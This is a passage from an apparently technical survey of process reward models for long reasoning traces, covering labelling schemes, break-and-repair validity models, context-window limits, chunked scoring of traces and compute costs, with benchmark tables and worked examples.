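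| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 |

(The precision and recall in the third row imply an F1 of 0.769, so one of the figures may be a misprint.)

The three PRMs in the middle approve nearly all the right steps but also many wrong ones. The fourth row implies that at most 62% of the test steps were right, so a scorer that approved everything would have an F1 of at most 0.76. If the true share is near that limit, the middle three do hardly better than approving everything. The new PRM has an advantage on this test because o1 also helped label the test.

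Choosing among 64 solutions is a fairer comparison because it depends only on the final answers. The new PRM reached 81.6% on the 500 MATH problems, against 77.8% for the next best, and tied for first place on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with eight correct. Yang and colleagues also tested PRMs on traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They gave each PRM ten attempts per AIME problem, at most two of them correct, and used simple rules to split the attempts into steps. The new PRM picked a correct attempt for 15 or 16 of the 30 problems, depending on the rule, compared with 10 or 11 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

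The new PRM's lead over the average of the other PRMs was wider on problem sets with longer solutions. It was 0.4 points on GSM8K, where solutions averaged 2,339 tokens, and 8.0 points on AIME 2024, where they averaged 12,908. But the sets with longer solutions are also harder, and the GSM8K scores left little room for improvement. Steps on AIME were also long, at about 500 tokens each, so a mistake and its correction could often fall within a single step.

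It is less clear that the labels after the first error caused the improvement. Yang and colleagues removed those labels and added more solutions to restore the total number of labels. In best-of-64, the resulting PRM matched the one trained with the later labels on MATH, at 79.2%, and got five AIME problems right instead of seven. The later labels let developers get more training data from each solution, which is useful when long traces are expensive to produce. But this experiment gives only weak evidence that a PRM learns something from them that it couldn't learn from more first errors.

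### Monte Carlo labels when rollouts correct themselves

Monte Carlo labels can continue past the first error, since a program can start rollouts from any step. But they measure value, which depends on the model that generates the rollouts. Yang and colleagues used two models, one based on Qwen2.5-7B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B, to produce hard labels for the same 1,000 solutions. The two sets of labels agreed on only 79% of steps. Agreement was lower for solutions with more steps, which suggests it could be lower still for traces with hundreds of steps.

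Some of this disagreement is chance, because each label rests on a handful of rollouts. Some may reflect a real difference between the models, since one can have a good chance of succeeding from a point where the other usually fails. That difference belongs in the label if the label should predict a particular model's success, but not if it should describe the step itself, which is the same text whichever model continues it.

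Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, try to remove the effect of self-correction. For each rollout that reaches the right answer, a language model judges whether it got there by explicitly correcting the step in question. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With $c_{j,t} = 1$ when rollout $j$ corrects step $t$, and 0 otherwise, the hard label becomes

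$$y_t = \max_j \; \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]\,(1 - c_{j,t})$$

All six successful rollouts from step 1 of the rectangle example have to abandon a + b = 20 to get the right answer. If the judge catches every correction, no successes remain and the step's label changes from right to wrong. Step 2's label should change too, provided the judge counts a new sum as a correction of the equation built on the old one. A rollout that writes a + b = 10 without mentioning the error could still count as a success, because the rule covers only explicit corrections.

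Xie and colleagues compared the new labels with human ones from PRM800K. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, F1 rose by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which of seven models wrote the rollouts. A PRM trained on the corrected labels reached an average F1 of 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels. They then retrained it several times, each time replacing any label that differed too much from the PRM's prediction, which raised its average F1 to 57.4. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had far more training data, scores 73.5 on the same test.

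In one of their examples, which involves the prime factors of 10101, the solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM with ordinary labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, the one with corrected labels gave it 42.6, and the retrained one gave it 35.8. Scores for the next step, which uses 481 as the largest prime factor, fell similarly.

These experiments all used Qwen2.5 models, which don't write thinking traces, and a maximum length of 4,096 tokens. The rule might work less well for reasoning models, because they often doubt steps that are right. If a rollout withdraws a correct step and then reaches the answer by another route, the rule discards a legitimate success. The step is still labeled correct if at least one rollout succeeds without withdrawing it, but that may be hard to get if every rollout runs to thousands of tokens and rechecks everything.

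### Tracking breaks and repairs

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build the second meaning of the label into the PRM itself. After each step, the derivation is either valid, with no unresolved error, or invalid. The PRM outputs two probabilities for step $t$. The break probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step makes a valid derivation invalid, and the repair probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it makes an invalid one valid again. Together they fill a two-by-two matrix $M_t$, with a row for each state before the step and a column for each state after it:

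| | Valid after the step | Invalid after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid before the step | $1-\alpha_t$ | $\alpha_t$ |
| Invalid before the step | $\beta_t$ | $1-\beta_t$ |

If $g_t$ is the probability that the derivation is valid after step $t$, then

$$[\,g_t,\; 1-g_t\,] = [\,g_{t-1},\; 1-g_{t-1}\,]\,M_t, \qquad g_0 = 1$$

Multiplying this out gives $g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\beta_t$. A derivation is valid now if it was valid and the step didn't break it, or if it was invalid and the step repaired it. Gan and colleagues use $g_t$ as the step's score. Here are three steps with invented probabilities:

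| Step | Break | Repair | Calculation | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.19 × 0.95 + 0.81 × 0.90 | 0.91 |

Step 2 probably breaks the derivation and step 3 probably repairs it. If repair were impossible, validity could only fall, and it would be 0.17 after step 3. The difference is much larger in a long trace. With a 1% chance of a break at every step and no repair, validity after 1,700 steps would be about 4 in 100 million. If each step also had a 20% chance of repairing an invalid derivation, validity would settle at about 95%.

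This design lets the PRM learn from both step labels and outcome labels. When a step has a label, training compares it with $g_t$. When a solution has only an outcome label, training compares that label with the validity after the last step, $g_T$, and the error signal passes back through the matrices to earlier steps. Gan and colleagues took their step-labelled solutions from a fifth of PRM800K and used three outcome-labelled solutions for each one.

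How far back the outcome signal reaches is easy to calculate. Write $\kappa_t = 1 - \alpha_t - \beta_t$, so that the update becomes $g_t = \beta_t + \kappa_t\, g_{t-1}$. A small change in validity before step $t$ is then multiplied by $\kappa_t$, and the effects of an early step on the final validity are

$$\frac{\partial g_T}{\partial \alpha_t} = -\,g_{t-1}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\kappa_j, \qquad \frac{\partial g_T}{\partial \beta_t} = (1-g_{t-1})\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\kappa_j$$

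In the three-step example, $\kappa$ is 0.1 for step 2 and 0.05 for step 3, so their product is 0.005. Lowering validity after step 1 from 0.90 to 0 would therefore lower the final figure only from 0.9095 to 0.905.

Gan and colleagues measured $\kappa$ in their trained PRM and found a mean of 0.124 and a median of 0.092. Over 200 later steps, the product is about $10^{-181}$ if every step has the mean value and about $10^{-207}$ if every step has the median. $\kappa$ had an absolute value below 0.2 at 79% of steps. If 158 of the 200 steps were like that and the other 42 passed on the signal at full strength, the product would still be below $10^{-110}$, far too small for the number format used in training. A value of 0.9 at every step would leave less than a billionth of the signal, and keeping 13% of it would take a value of about 0.99.

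Some forgetting is desirable, because earlier errors shouldn't matter after a real repair. But this PRM gives high repair probabilities to steps that repair nothing. In Gan and colleagues' example of a correct solution to a counting problem, the last step only restates the answer, but its repair probability is 0.835. This is probably because the factor $1-g_{t-1}$ in the second formula is close to zero when the derivation is already valid, so training does very little to keep the repair probability low. The running state is therefore closer to a new judgment of the latest step than to a record of the whole derivation.

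PRM800K is of little use here because it has almost no labelled repairs. Gan and colleagues checked the repair probabilities by having another language model label about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps. The probabilities were generally higher for real recoveries than for errors that persisted, so the PRM had learned something about repair, mostly from outcomes.

The method did best in search, where a program kept four partial solutions at a time, extended each in 12 ways and used the PRM to choose the next four. This solved 79.8% of the 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.8% using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. On problems from Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam, the figures were 67.9% and 59.3%. In reinforcement learning, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for GRPO with outcome rewards alone. The best-of-N averages were almost equal, at 74.4% and 74.1%. On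 ProcessBench, the method scored 65.8, below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's 70.5.

Gan and colleagues also trained a version with the repair probability fixed at zero. It scored 3.3 points lower in search, 2.2 in reinforcement learning, 1.3 on ProcessBench and 0.8 in best-of-N, so modelling repair helps even on ordinary solutions. Stopping the outcome signal from reaching earlier steps lowered the search score by 6.7 points. But with $\kappa$ at its mean, the signal would shrink to about 3 parts in 100,000 after five steps. Most of the benefit probably comes from the last few steps of each solution and carries over to judgements of earlier steps because the PRM uses the same weights for every step.

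The reasoning in these tests was short, with responses in reinforcement learning limited to 4,096 tokens and printed examples of four to nine steps. A state that is either valid or invalid may also be too crude for a long trace. Jiang and colleagues grouped the errors in Qwen3-8B's traces by their original cause and found an average of 6.9 groups per first solution to AIME 2025 problems. Repairing one group can leave several others in place, and a two-state model can't represent how many remain.

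### Judging only what the model still relies on

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the opposite assumption, that errors are permanent. On their weakest-link principle, a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is, and once a partial solution contains an error, every extension of it does too. This lets them train a PRM from final answers alone. The PRM gives each partial solution an error probability $p_t$, and a weighted average combines these into one error probability for the whole solution:

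$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\tau}}$$

The most suspicious points get the largest weights, and the constant $\tau$ controls how much larger those weights are. On ProcessBench, the PRM reached an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best of five other methods on the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

A trace that corrects its own mistake violates the principle. Suppose the PRM correctly gives the five steps of the rectangle example error probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With $\tau = 1$, the value in the main experiments, the combined error probability is 0.58. The final answer is right, so training pushes this combined probability towards zero. It pushes more than twice as hard on each of the first two steps as on any of the others, so the PRM learns to give low error probabilities to steps it had correctly marked as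 wrong.

A few such cases do little damage. When Jia and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with flawed ones still labelled correct, average F1 on ProcessBench fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. But if most long traces contain a repaired mistake, the share of misleading labels would be far higher than any they tested.

In an appendix, they outline how the principle could apply to backtracking. Each premise or conclusion becomes a node in a graph, with arrows to whatever the model derives from it. When the model retracts a claim, a program deletes the claim's node and the nodes of any conclusions the model drops with it. The program then writes out the remaining graph as an ordinary solution for the PRM to judge. If the error probability falls after a step, that means the step improved the derivation.

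After step 3 of the rectangle example, the graph would contain the perimeter, the area and a + b = 10, but neither a + b = 20 nor the equation derived from it. The weakest-link principle would then hold again, because the text being judged would contain no retracted mistakes. The PRM could also credit step 3 for the repair without crediting step 1.

This seems like the cleanest answer to what a label should mean, but Jia and colleagues haven't tested it. Their solutions typically had no more than a few dozen steps and no backtracking. To use the idea on a real trace, a program would have to work out after every step which earlier claims the model still relies on. That is easy when the correction comes one line after the mistake, but much harder when the model writes "so the earlier bound was wrong" 20,000 tokens later without specifying which bound.

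## How much of a trace a scorer can read and use

A scorer can connect a correction to a mistake 20,000 tokens earlier only if both passages fit in its context window. Even then, it may work well only on traces far shorter than the window allows. It may have been trained on much shorter examples, and it may miss errors in a long text that it would catch in a short one.

### The context window

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which researchers often use as a baseline, has a window of only 4,096 tokens. Its configuration file sets this limit under `max_position_embeddings`. Comments in *ActPRM / configuration_qwen2.py*, the configuration code for another PRM with this architecture, define that setting as the longest sequence the model might ever be given. The limit seems to come from the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, because *Qwen2.5 Math 7B SHARP Step*, another PRM built on it, has the same limit.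 Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM also uses this base, so its context length is very probably the same, though its model card doesn't give one.

A window of 4,096 tokens is plenty for a school-level solution but holds only a small part of a long trace. At 30 tokens per step, it fits about 130 of the roughly 2,900 steps in an average response on the MathArena Apex problems, and fewer once the problem itself is included.

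When a trace is too long for the scorer's context window, some programs reject it, while others keep only the beginning. The later steps then get no score, but the average of the remaining scores can be mistaken for a score of the whole trace. Cutting from the front would keep the ending but lose the problem statement. Even million-token windows don't always prevent truncation. Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, put five traces in each prompt alongside a long document and had to cut each trace to its first 50,000 characters, or very roughly 12,500 tokens.

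A program can also run Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B past its limit, because the model encodes each token's position with a formula that works for any position. The model can still output a number between 0 and 1 for step 2,000, but that number may mean very little, and the output includes no warning.

Developers can extend a model's context window with more training. *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that more than 30% of outputs from Qwen2.5-Math models hit the length limit during training. The researchers raised the window of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens and allowed outputs of up to 8,192 tokens. A PRM developer could do the same, but would also need long traces with step labels to train on.

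### The length seen in training

A large context window is not much use if the PRM learned from short examples. RLHFlow, an open-source project, built a PRM on Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts about 128,000 tokens, but trained it on blocks of only 8,192 tokens. The developers made these blocks by joining solutions end to end and splitting the result, so most blocks probably held many short solutions.

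Developers also tested these PRMs on short text. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Qwen's researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-PRM choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write thinking traces. Over seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter PRM averaged 67.6% and the 72-billion-parameter version averaged 69.3%. These good results aren't evidence that either PRM can judge a thinking trace.

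In the results from the previous section, Yang and colleagues' PRM had its largest lead on AIME 2024. The average solution there was about three times as long as the window of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the PRMs they compared it with, so part of the lead could come from that short window instead of the new labels.

### Finding errors in real traces

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well scorers find mistakes in thinking traces. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 are on mathematics, 373 are on programming, and the rest are on science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

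A program cut each trace at blank lines, and GPT-4 grouped the pieces into sections that each cover one sub-task, so that the labelling would be manageable. The average trace has 16 sections. After automatic checks had picked out traces likely to contain mistakes, people with master's degrees or doctorates labelled every section, including those after the first error. They recorded whether the section contained an error and, if so, where the error began and how to correct it. They also recorded whether the section was useful, changed strategy, or reflected on earlier work. Labelling cost about $15 per trace.

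He and colleagues tested PRMs against critics, which are general language models that read the trace and list the wrong sections. A PRM only outputs scores, so they had to choose how low a score counts as an error. Their threshold was

$$t = \mu - \sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the PRM's scores over the whole dataset and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If the mean were 0.80 and the standard deviation 0.25, every section that scored below 0.55 would count as wrong. They didn't reuse a threshold from a benchmark like ProcessBench because scores on long traces may have a different distribution. They calculated F1 for each trace and then took the average.

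| Scorer | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | Critic | 37.4 | 57.2 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Critic | 35.4 | 49.9 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | 32.7 | 29.2 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | Critic | 30.6 | 27.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 35.0 | 30.3 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 29.4 | 28.2 | 26.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data | PRM | 15.6 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
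| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B | PRM | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The best critic found a bit over half of the wrong sections, and most of the sections it flagged were correct. The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. o1-preview tended to treat traces as correct, and R1 sometimes didn't follow the critique instructions. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the table is a poor guide to judges built in 2026.

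The PRM figures depend heavily on the threshold. In an appendix, He and colleagues instead set it so that the lowest 5% of all scores fell below it. F1 rose from 29.2 to 46.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, above the best critic's score, and from 2.2 to 23.5 for the Skywork PRM. They consider these figures too generous because the rule makes every PRM flag a fixed share of sections. With 16 sections per trace, 5% is less than one section, yet the Qwen PRM reportedly found 74% of the errors with a precision of only 40%. It must have flagged far more than 5% of sections, perhaps because the 5% applied to smaller units.

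Another of their tests needs no threshold. They checked how often the section that each PRM scored lowest in a trace was actually wrong. The rate was 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 32% for the Skywork PRM and 13% for the Llama-based one. If two of a trace's 16 sections are wrong, a random pick finds one of them 12.5% of the time. The Qwen PRM's scores clearly contain useful information about errors, and the Skywork PRM's F1 of 2.2 is probably due more to the threshold than to an inability to detect errors.

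### Why steady scores may not mean understanding

The critics GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but every critic did markedly worse at 4,000 to 7,000. PRMs scored lower overall, but their scores changed less with length. He et al. think length affected PRMs less because they evaluate the sections in sequence, while a critic has to process the whole output at once.

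Steady accuracy across a long trace doesn't necessarily show that a PRM uses the earlier text. A PRM that reacts mainly to the current line, for example to a sum that doesn't add up, would do about as well at token 12,000 as at token 500. It would miss any step that looks fine alone but conflicts with something much earlier. The average DeltaBench trace is longer than the Qwen PRM's window, so for many traces this PRM either read only part of the text or ran past its configured limit.

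The pattern of errors fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Most models in the benchmark were best at recognising calculation errors, which a reader can often check from a few lines, and worst at strategy errors, which require reading more of the trace. Low scores also have less room to fall, and a scorer that gave every section the same grade would be perfectly steady.

A direct test would be to change a condition early in the trace so that a later step becomes wrong, then check whether that step's score drops. If it doesn't, the PRM isn't using the early text when it scores that step.

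The critics' decline is also hard to interpret, because longer traces tend to come from harder problems, where errors are probably harder to spot at any length. And DeltaBench's traces are short by present standards. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Free()*, report that Qwen3-235B-A22B averages between 19,900 and 32,300 tokens on six sets of hard problems, and even the lowest average is well above DeltaBench's maximum.

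### Does length itself reduce accuracy?

A test can separate the effect of length from that of difficulty only if the task stays the same while the text grows. The closest evidence comes from Zou and Tang, who tested three 2026 models with context windows of about a million tokens on MRCRv2. In this benchmark, the model must match a final request to the right one of several similar earlier exchanges. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

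| Model | About 256,000 tokens | About 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 79.8 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.2 | 42.6 |

Two of the three models got worse, one of them much worse, and none was reliable at either length. Some of the failures may be technical, because blocked or malformed responses also counted as wrong. The texts are also several times longer than most thinking traces, so we can't infer from these results how much accuracy a scorer loses between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens.

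Marjanović and colleagues provide some evidence at lengths closer to those of traces. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to state a random historical fact, solve ten AIME problems, and then repeat the fact. In 30% of 50 attempts, R1 failed to state a fact at the start. In the rest, it repeated the fact correctly nearly 85% of the time, so it lost about one fact in seven despite the instruction to repeat it. A scorer has a harder job, because it isn't told in advance which of hundreds of statements will matter.

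Long contexts also seem to interfere with writing a trace. Zheng and colleagues collected 480 attempts by Qwen3-8B at AIME problems. Of the 31 that reached the context limit, 26 had fallen into repetitive loops. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Qwen3-235B-A22B got none right when its trace ran past 80,000 tokens. The hardest questions may simply produce the longest traces. But when a trained module deleted obsolete text as the model worked, accuracy on these cases rose to about 50% with a context about 45% shorter, which suggests that the obsolete text was part of the problem. The size of the rise is less informative, because the original attempts had all failed and a second attempt would probably have done somewhat better anyway.

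### Reading a trace in chunks

If a scorer works poorly on long text, a program can give it the trace one chunk at a time. How well this works depends on how the program handles facts from outside the chunk.

In an invented trace of 32,000 tokens, the model derives the equation x − √x − 6 = 0 on the way to the answer. At token 2,000, it sets u = √x and notes that u can't be negative. It then spends a long time on another part of the problem before solving u² − u − 6 = 0 at token 21,000. It gets u = 3 or u = −2 and concludes that x is 9 or 4. The algebra is right, but u = −2 violates the earlier condition, and x = 4 doesn't satisfy the original equation. The next table shows what different methods would give the scorer.

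| Method | What the scorer reads with the later step | Can it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | Everything up to token 21,000 | Yes, if it still uses the condition |
| Eight separate chunks | Tokens 20,001 to 24,000 | No |
| Windows of 4,000 tokens that overlap by 1,000 | Tokens 18,001 to 22,000 | No |
| Chunks with a running list of facts | Tokens 20,001 to 24,000 and the list | Yes, if the list still has the condition |
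| A map of the trace | The two passages that the map connects | Yes, if the map connects them |

**Separate chunks.** A program cuts the trace into equal chunks, adds the problem statement to each, has the scorer judge each chunk, and joins the results. The scorer can catch calculation errors, contradictions within a chunk, and conflicts with the problem statement, but not conflicts between chunks. It may also raise false alarms, because a chunk that opens with "using the bound from before" depends on a bound the scorer can't see.

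If two statements were in random places in the trace, they would share one of eight chunks only one time in eight. Real dependencies are mostly more local than that. A line usually builds on the few lines before it, and a model that returns to an old result often restates it first, which puts a copy close to where it is needed. For two statements $d$ tokens apart and chunks of length $L$, the chance that a chunk contains both is

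$$P = 1 - \frac{d}{L} \qquad (d < L)$$

if the position of the cut is random. Statements 500 tokens apart therefore share a 4,000-token chunk 87.5% of the time. The scorer will still miss violations of conditions, definitions and interim results that the model states once and uses much later. Such errors may be uncommon, but they are also the ones for which long-range reading matters.

**Overlapping windows.** Here each chunk starts before the previous one ends. With an overlap of $O$ tokens, the chance becomes

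$$P = \min\left(1,\; \frac{L-d}{L-O}\right) \qquad (d < L)$$

so any two statements no more than $O$ tokens apart always appear together in some window. For statements 2,000 tokens apart, an overlap of 1,000 raises the chance from 50% to 67%. The scorer reads about a third more text in return. Overlap fixes most of the damage from unlucky cuts but does nothing for statements further apart than a window. In the example, a window would need to cover more than 19,000 tokens.

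A scorer can read a long trace in chunks and keep a running list of the facts, definitions and conditions that later work might use. It reads each new chunk together with the list, then updates the list. It should also delete claims that the model retracts. In principle, this can catch a step that violates an earlier condition, however far back the condition was stated, as long as it is on the list.

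Small losses accumulate, though. In the example, the scorer has to record that u can't be negative and then keep that condition through four updates. If it has a 95% chance of succeeding each time, the condition is still on the list 77% of the time when the scorer reaches the sixth chunk. In an 86,100-token trace with 22 chunks, a condition from the first chunk would reach the last only 34% of the time. The program could forbid deletions, but then the list would keep growing and retracted claims would stay on it. A false claim on the list is worse than a missing one, because the scorer may approve steps that build on it and reject the step that corrects it.

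Choosing what to keep is also hard. Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro delete redundant text from Qwen3-8B's traces while the model was working. Gemini often removed useful clues, which Qwen3-8B then had to work out again. Average accuracy was 45.6% with Gemini's deletions, 44.2% without deletion, and 48.1% with a module trained to make the deletions. To get training examples for that module, they ran eight rollouts from the original text and eight from the shortened text, and kept a deletion only if accuracy didn't fall; 6,648 of about 8,000 candidates passed. A developer could train a list-writer for a scorer similarly, by keeping only lists that leave the verdicts on later steps unchanged.

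The list should go before the chunk, and Zou and Tang give a mathematical reason. Suppose a reader processes a text once and has to track which of $m$ possible states it is in. If it knows the starting state beforehand, it only needs to store the current state, which takes $b = \log_2 m$ bits. If it learns the starting state afterwards, it may have to remember where each of the $m$ possible starts would have led. There are $m^m$ such patterns, so in the worst case this takes

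$$\log_2 m^m = m \log_2 m = b\,2^b$$

bits. With four states, that means 8 bits instead of 2. With 1,024 states, it means 10,240 bits instead of 10. Similarly, a scorer that already knows u can't be negative can check each line as it comes. A scorer that learns this at the end has to look back for every line that might conflict with it.

Language models can look back at earlier tokens, so they don't face this worst case directly, but the order still matters in practice. Zou and Tang had three models attempt long-text tasks five times, then try again with their earlier traces placed either before or after the text. Putting the traces first scored higher in 26 of 27 comparisons. When asked to find every node that points to a given node in a huge graph, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview got 29.2% of answers exactly right on the first attempt, 43.0% with its traces after the text, and 81.8% with them before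 it. The models were answering questions rather than looking for errors, but a list of facts should help a scorer for much the same reason.

### Mapping the trace first

A scorer could instead start with an outline of the whole trace and use it to choose which passages to read together. In the example, the outline might have one entry for the substitution and another for the solution of the quadratic, with a link between them. The scorer could then read both passages in full without the roughly 18,000 tokens in between. This fails if the first entry is only "simplifies the equation", because the scorer then has no reason to look there for a condition on u.

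*REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that works partly in this way. It first splits the trace at words like "wait" and "alternatively". A language model then groups the pieces into larger blocks, gives each a role, such as an intermediate answer or a check, and links blocks that continue, verify or abandon one another. Within a block, the tool labels smaller operations, such as recalling a fact or doing a calculation. Its search for errors is similar to keeping a running list. One module reads the trace piece by piece and compresses what it has read, while another uses external tools to check doubtful claims.

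Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on 130 traces. They started with traces in which GPT-5.4 had found no errors, used GPT-5.4 to insert five types of mistakes, and checked the results by hand. Overall F1 ranged from 66.3 with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model to 82.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of inserted errors the tool found varied a lot by type.

| Type of error | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
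|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Overthinking | 84.5% | 88.3% |
| Formal errors, such as wrong arithmetic | 41.9% | 86.0% |
| Wrong facts or definitions | 38.1% | 66.7% |
| Logical errors, such as contradictions | 25.9% | 48.2% |

The overall scores look good mainly because the tool detects unsafe content and overthinking well. Even the best model missed more than half of the logical errors, which are the most relevant type for long-range reading because they include contradictions between different parts of a trace.

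Many of the other errors can be caught without long-range reading. In one example, the trace computes the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. GPT-5.4 changed an integral so that it came to 1/4 instead of 1/8, and in a later section it put the wrong denominator in a known formula. A scorer that read the trace in separate chunks could catch either mistake from the section that contains it.

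The maps were only moderately accurate. Averaged over five models, the tool gave the right role to 75% of the blocks it could match to the reference map. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the tool with the same models reading each trace in one go, so we don't know whether the mapping and compression improved error detection.

### Chunks that come from the reasoning method

Some reasoning methods already work in bounded pieces, which gives a scorer natural chunks to score. Zheng and colleagues' system pauses every 5,000 tokens to delete obsolete text, then continues from what is left. Zou and Tang describe the Markovian Thinker, which resets the context after each chunk and carries forward only a limited amount of text.

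Such methods remove one disadvantage of chunked scoring. In an ordinary trace, the reasoning model may have used a fact from 19,000 tokens earlier that the chunk scorer can't see. With the Markovian Thinker, the model writes each chunk using only the problem and the text it carried forward, so a scorer given the same input has everything the model had. The deletion method doesn't guarantee such short inputs, because the surviving text can still build up. Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B-A22B a 64,000-token window for the deletion method, half the ordinary model's window.

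The scorer can also inherit the model's mistakes about what to keep. If the model in the example drops the condition on u when it moves to a new chunk, it will accept u = −2, and so will a scorer with the same input. The scorer would need the original text to notice the missing condition, which brings back the problem of reading a long trace.

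## What it costs to score a long trace

A scorer that reads a whole trace once is fairly cheap to run. Costs rise when a model also has to generate text about the trace, to check its steps or label them for training. Developers pay for labels and training once per scorer, and for running the scorer on every trace.

### Running the scorer

Researchers usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications. A model with $P$ parameters uses about $2P$ FLOPs for each token it reads or writes, so *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) counts $2PT$ FLOPs for a reward model that reads $T$ tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter PRM and a 32,000-token trace, that is about $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs.

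A discriminative PRM produces all its scores in this one pass, so the number of steps hardly affects the compute required. By this estimate, the compute needed to read a trace, as a fraction of the compute needed to write it, is the PRM's size divided by the generator's. A 7-billion-parameter PRM adds 22% to the compute for a trace from a 32-billion-parameter model, but 175% for one from a 4-billion-parameter model.

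A generative verifier can instead make a separate call for each step. Xiong and colleagues prompt their judge this way, with the problem, all the earlier reasoning and the new step. If the trace has $K$ equal steps, the calls together read

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K} t\,\frac{T}{K} = \frac{T(K+1)}{2}$$

tokens. When each step has a fixed size $s$, $K$ is $T/s$ and the total is roughly $T^2/2s$, so doubling the length of the trace quadruples the reading.

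The next table compares the options for a trace of 32,000 tokens and 200 steps, assuming the verifier writes $J = 500$ tokens about each step, or $W = 8{,}000$ tokens when it checks the whole trace in one call.

| Scorer | Tokens read | Tokens written | Read in the example | Written in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative PRM | $T$ | 0 | 32,000 | 0 |
| Generative call per step | $T(K+1)/2$ | $KJ$ | 3.2 million | 100,000 |
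| The same with prefix caching | $T$ to $2T$ | $KJ$ | 32,000 to 64,000 | 100,000 |
| One generative call | $T$ | $W$ | 32,000 | 8,000 |

Prefix caching stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so a later call that begins with exactly the same text can skip that part. With Xiong and colleagues' prompt, the model would still process each step about twice, because the step appears under its own label in one call and as part of the history in the next. Without a cache, the model would process about fifty times as much text.

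The cache doesn't reduce how much the verifier has to write, and it takes up memory. It also stops helping at the first changed token, so if a program puts an updated list of facts before each new chunk, the model has to reprocess everything after the change. A PRM can't use the generator's cache unless the two share the same weights. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes two 7-billion-parameter PRMs that share all but the last four of their 28 layers. Running both would take about as much compute as running one 8-billion-parameter model, but only if they read identical text and the program shares the stored results.

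The $2P$ estimate also leaves out most of the cost of attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, put this at

$$4d \cdot \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

A model with $P$ parameters needs roughly $2PT$ FLOPs to read a trace of $T$ tokens, but this estimate leaves out the compute for attention between tokens. That compute is negligible for short solutions, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that it matches the compute for the feed-forward layers, usually the largest part of the model, at a context of about $3d$ tokens, where $d$ is the length of the vector that represents each token. With $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 12,000 tokens, so $2PT$ is noticeably too low for a 32,000-token trace. Newer models with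 sparse attention reduce the extra compute. Caching doesn't remove it, because the model still has to compute attention between each new token and the stored ones.

### Making the labels and training on them

Monte Carlo labels are far more expensive than any of this. Take the same trace with eight rollouts from each of its 200 steps. If a rollout is about as long as the rest of the original trace, it averages 16,000 tokens, and the total is

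$$N \cdot K \cdot \frac{T}{2} = 8 \times 200 \times 16{,}000 = 25.6 \text{ million tokens,}$$

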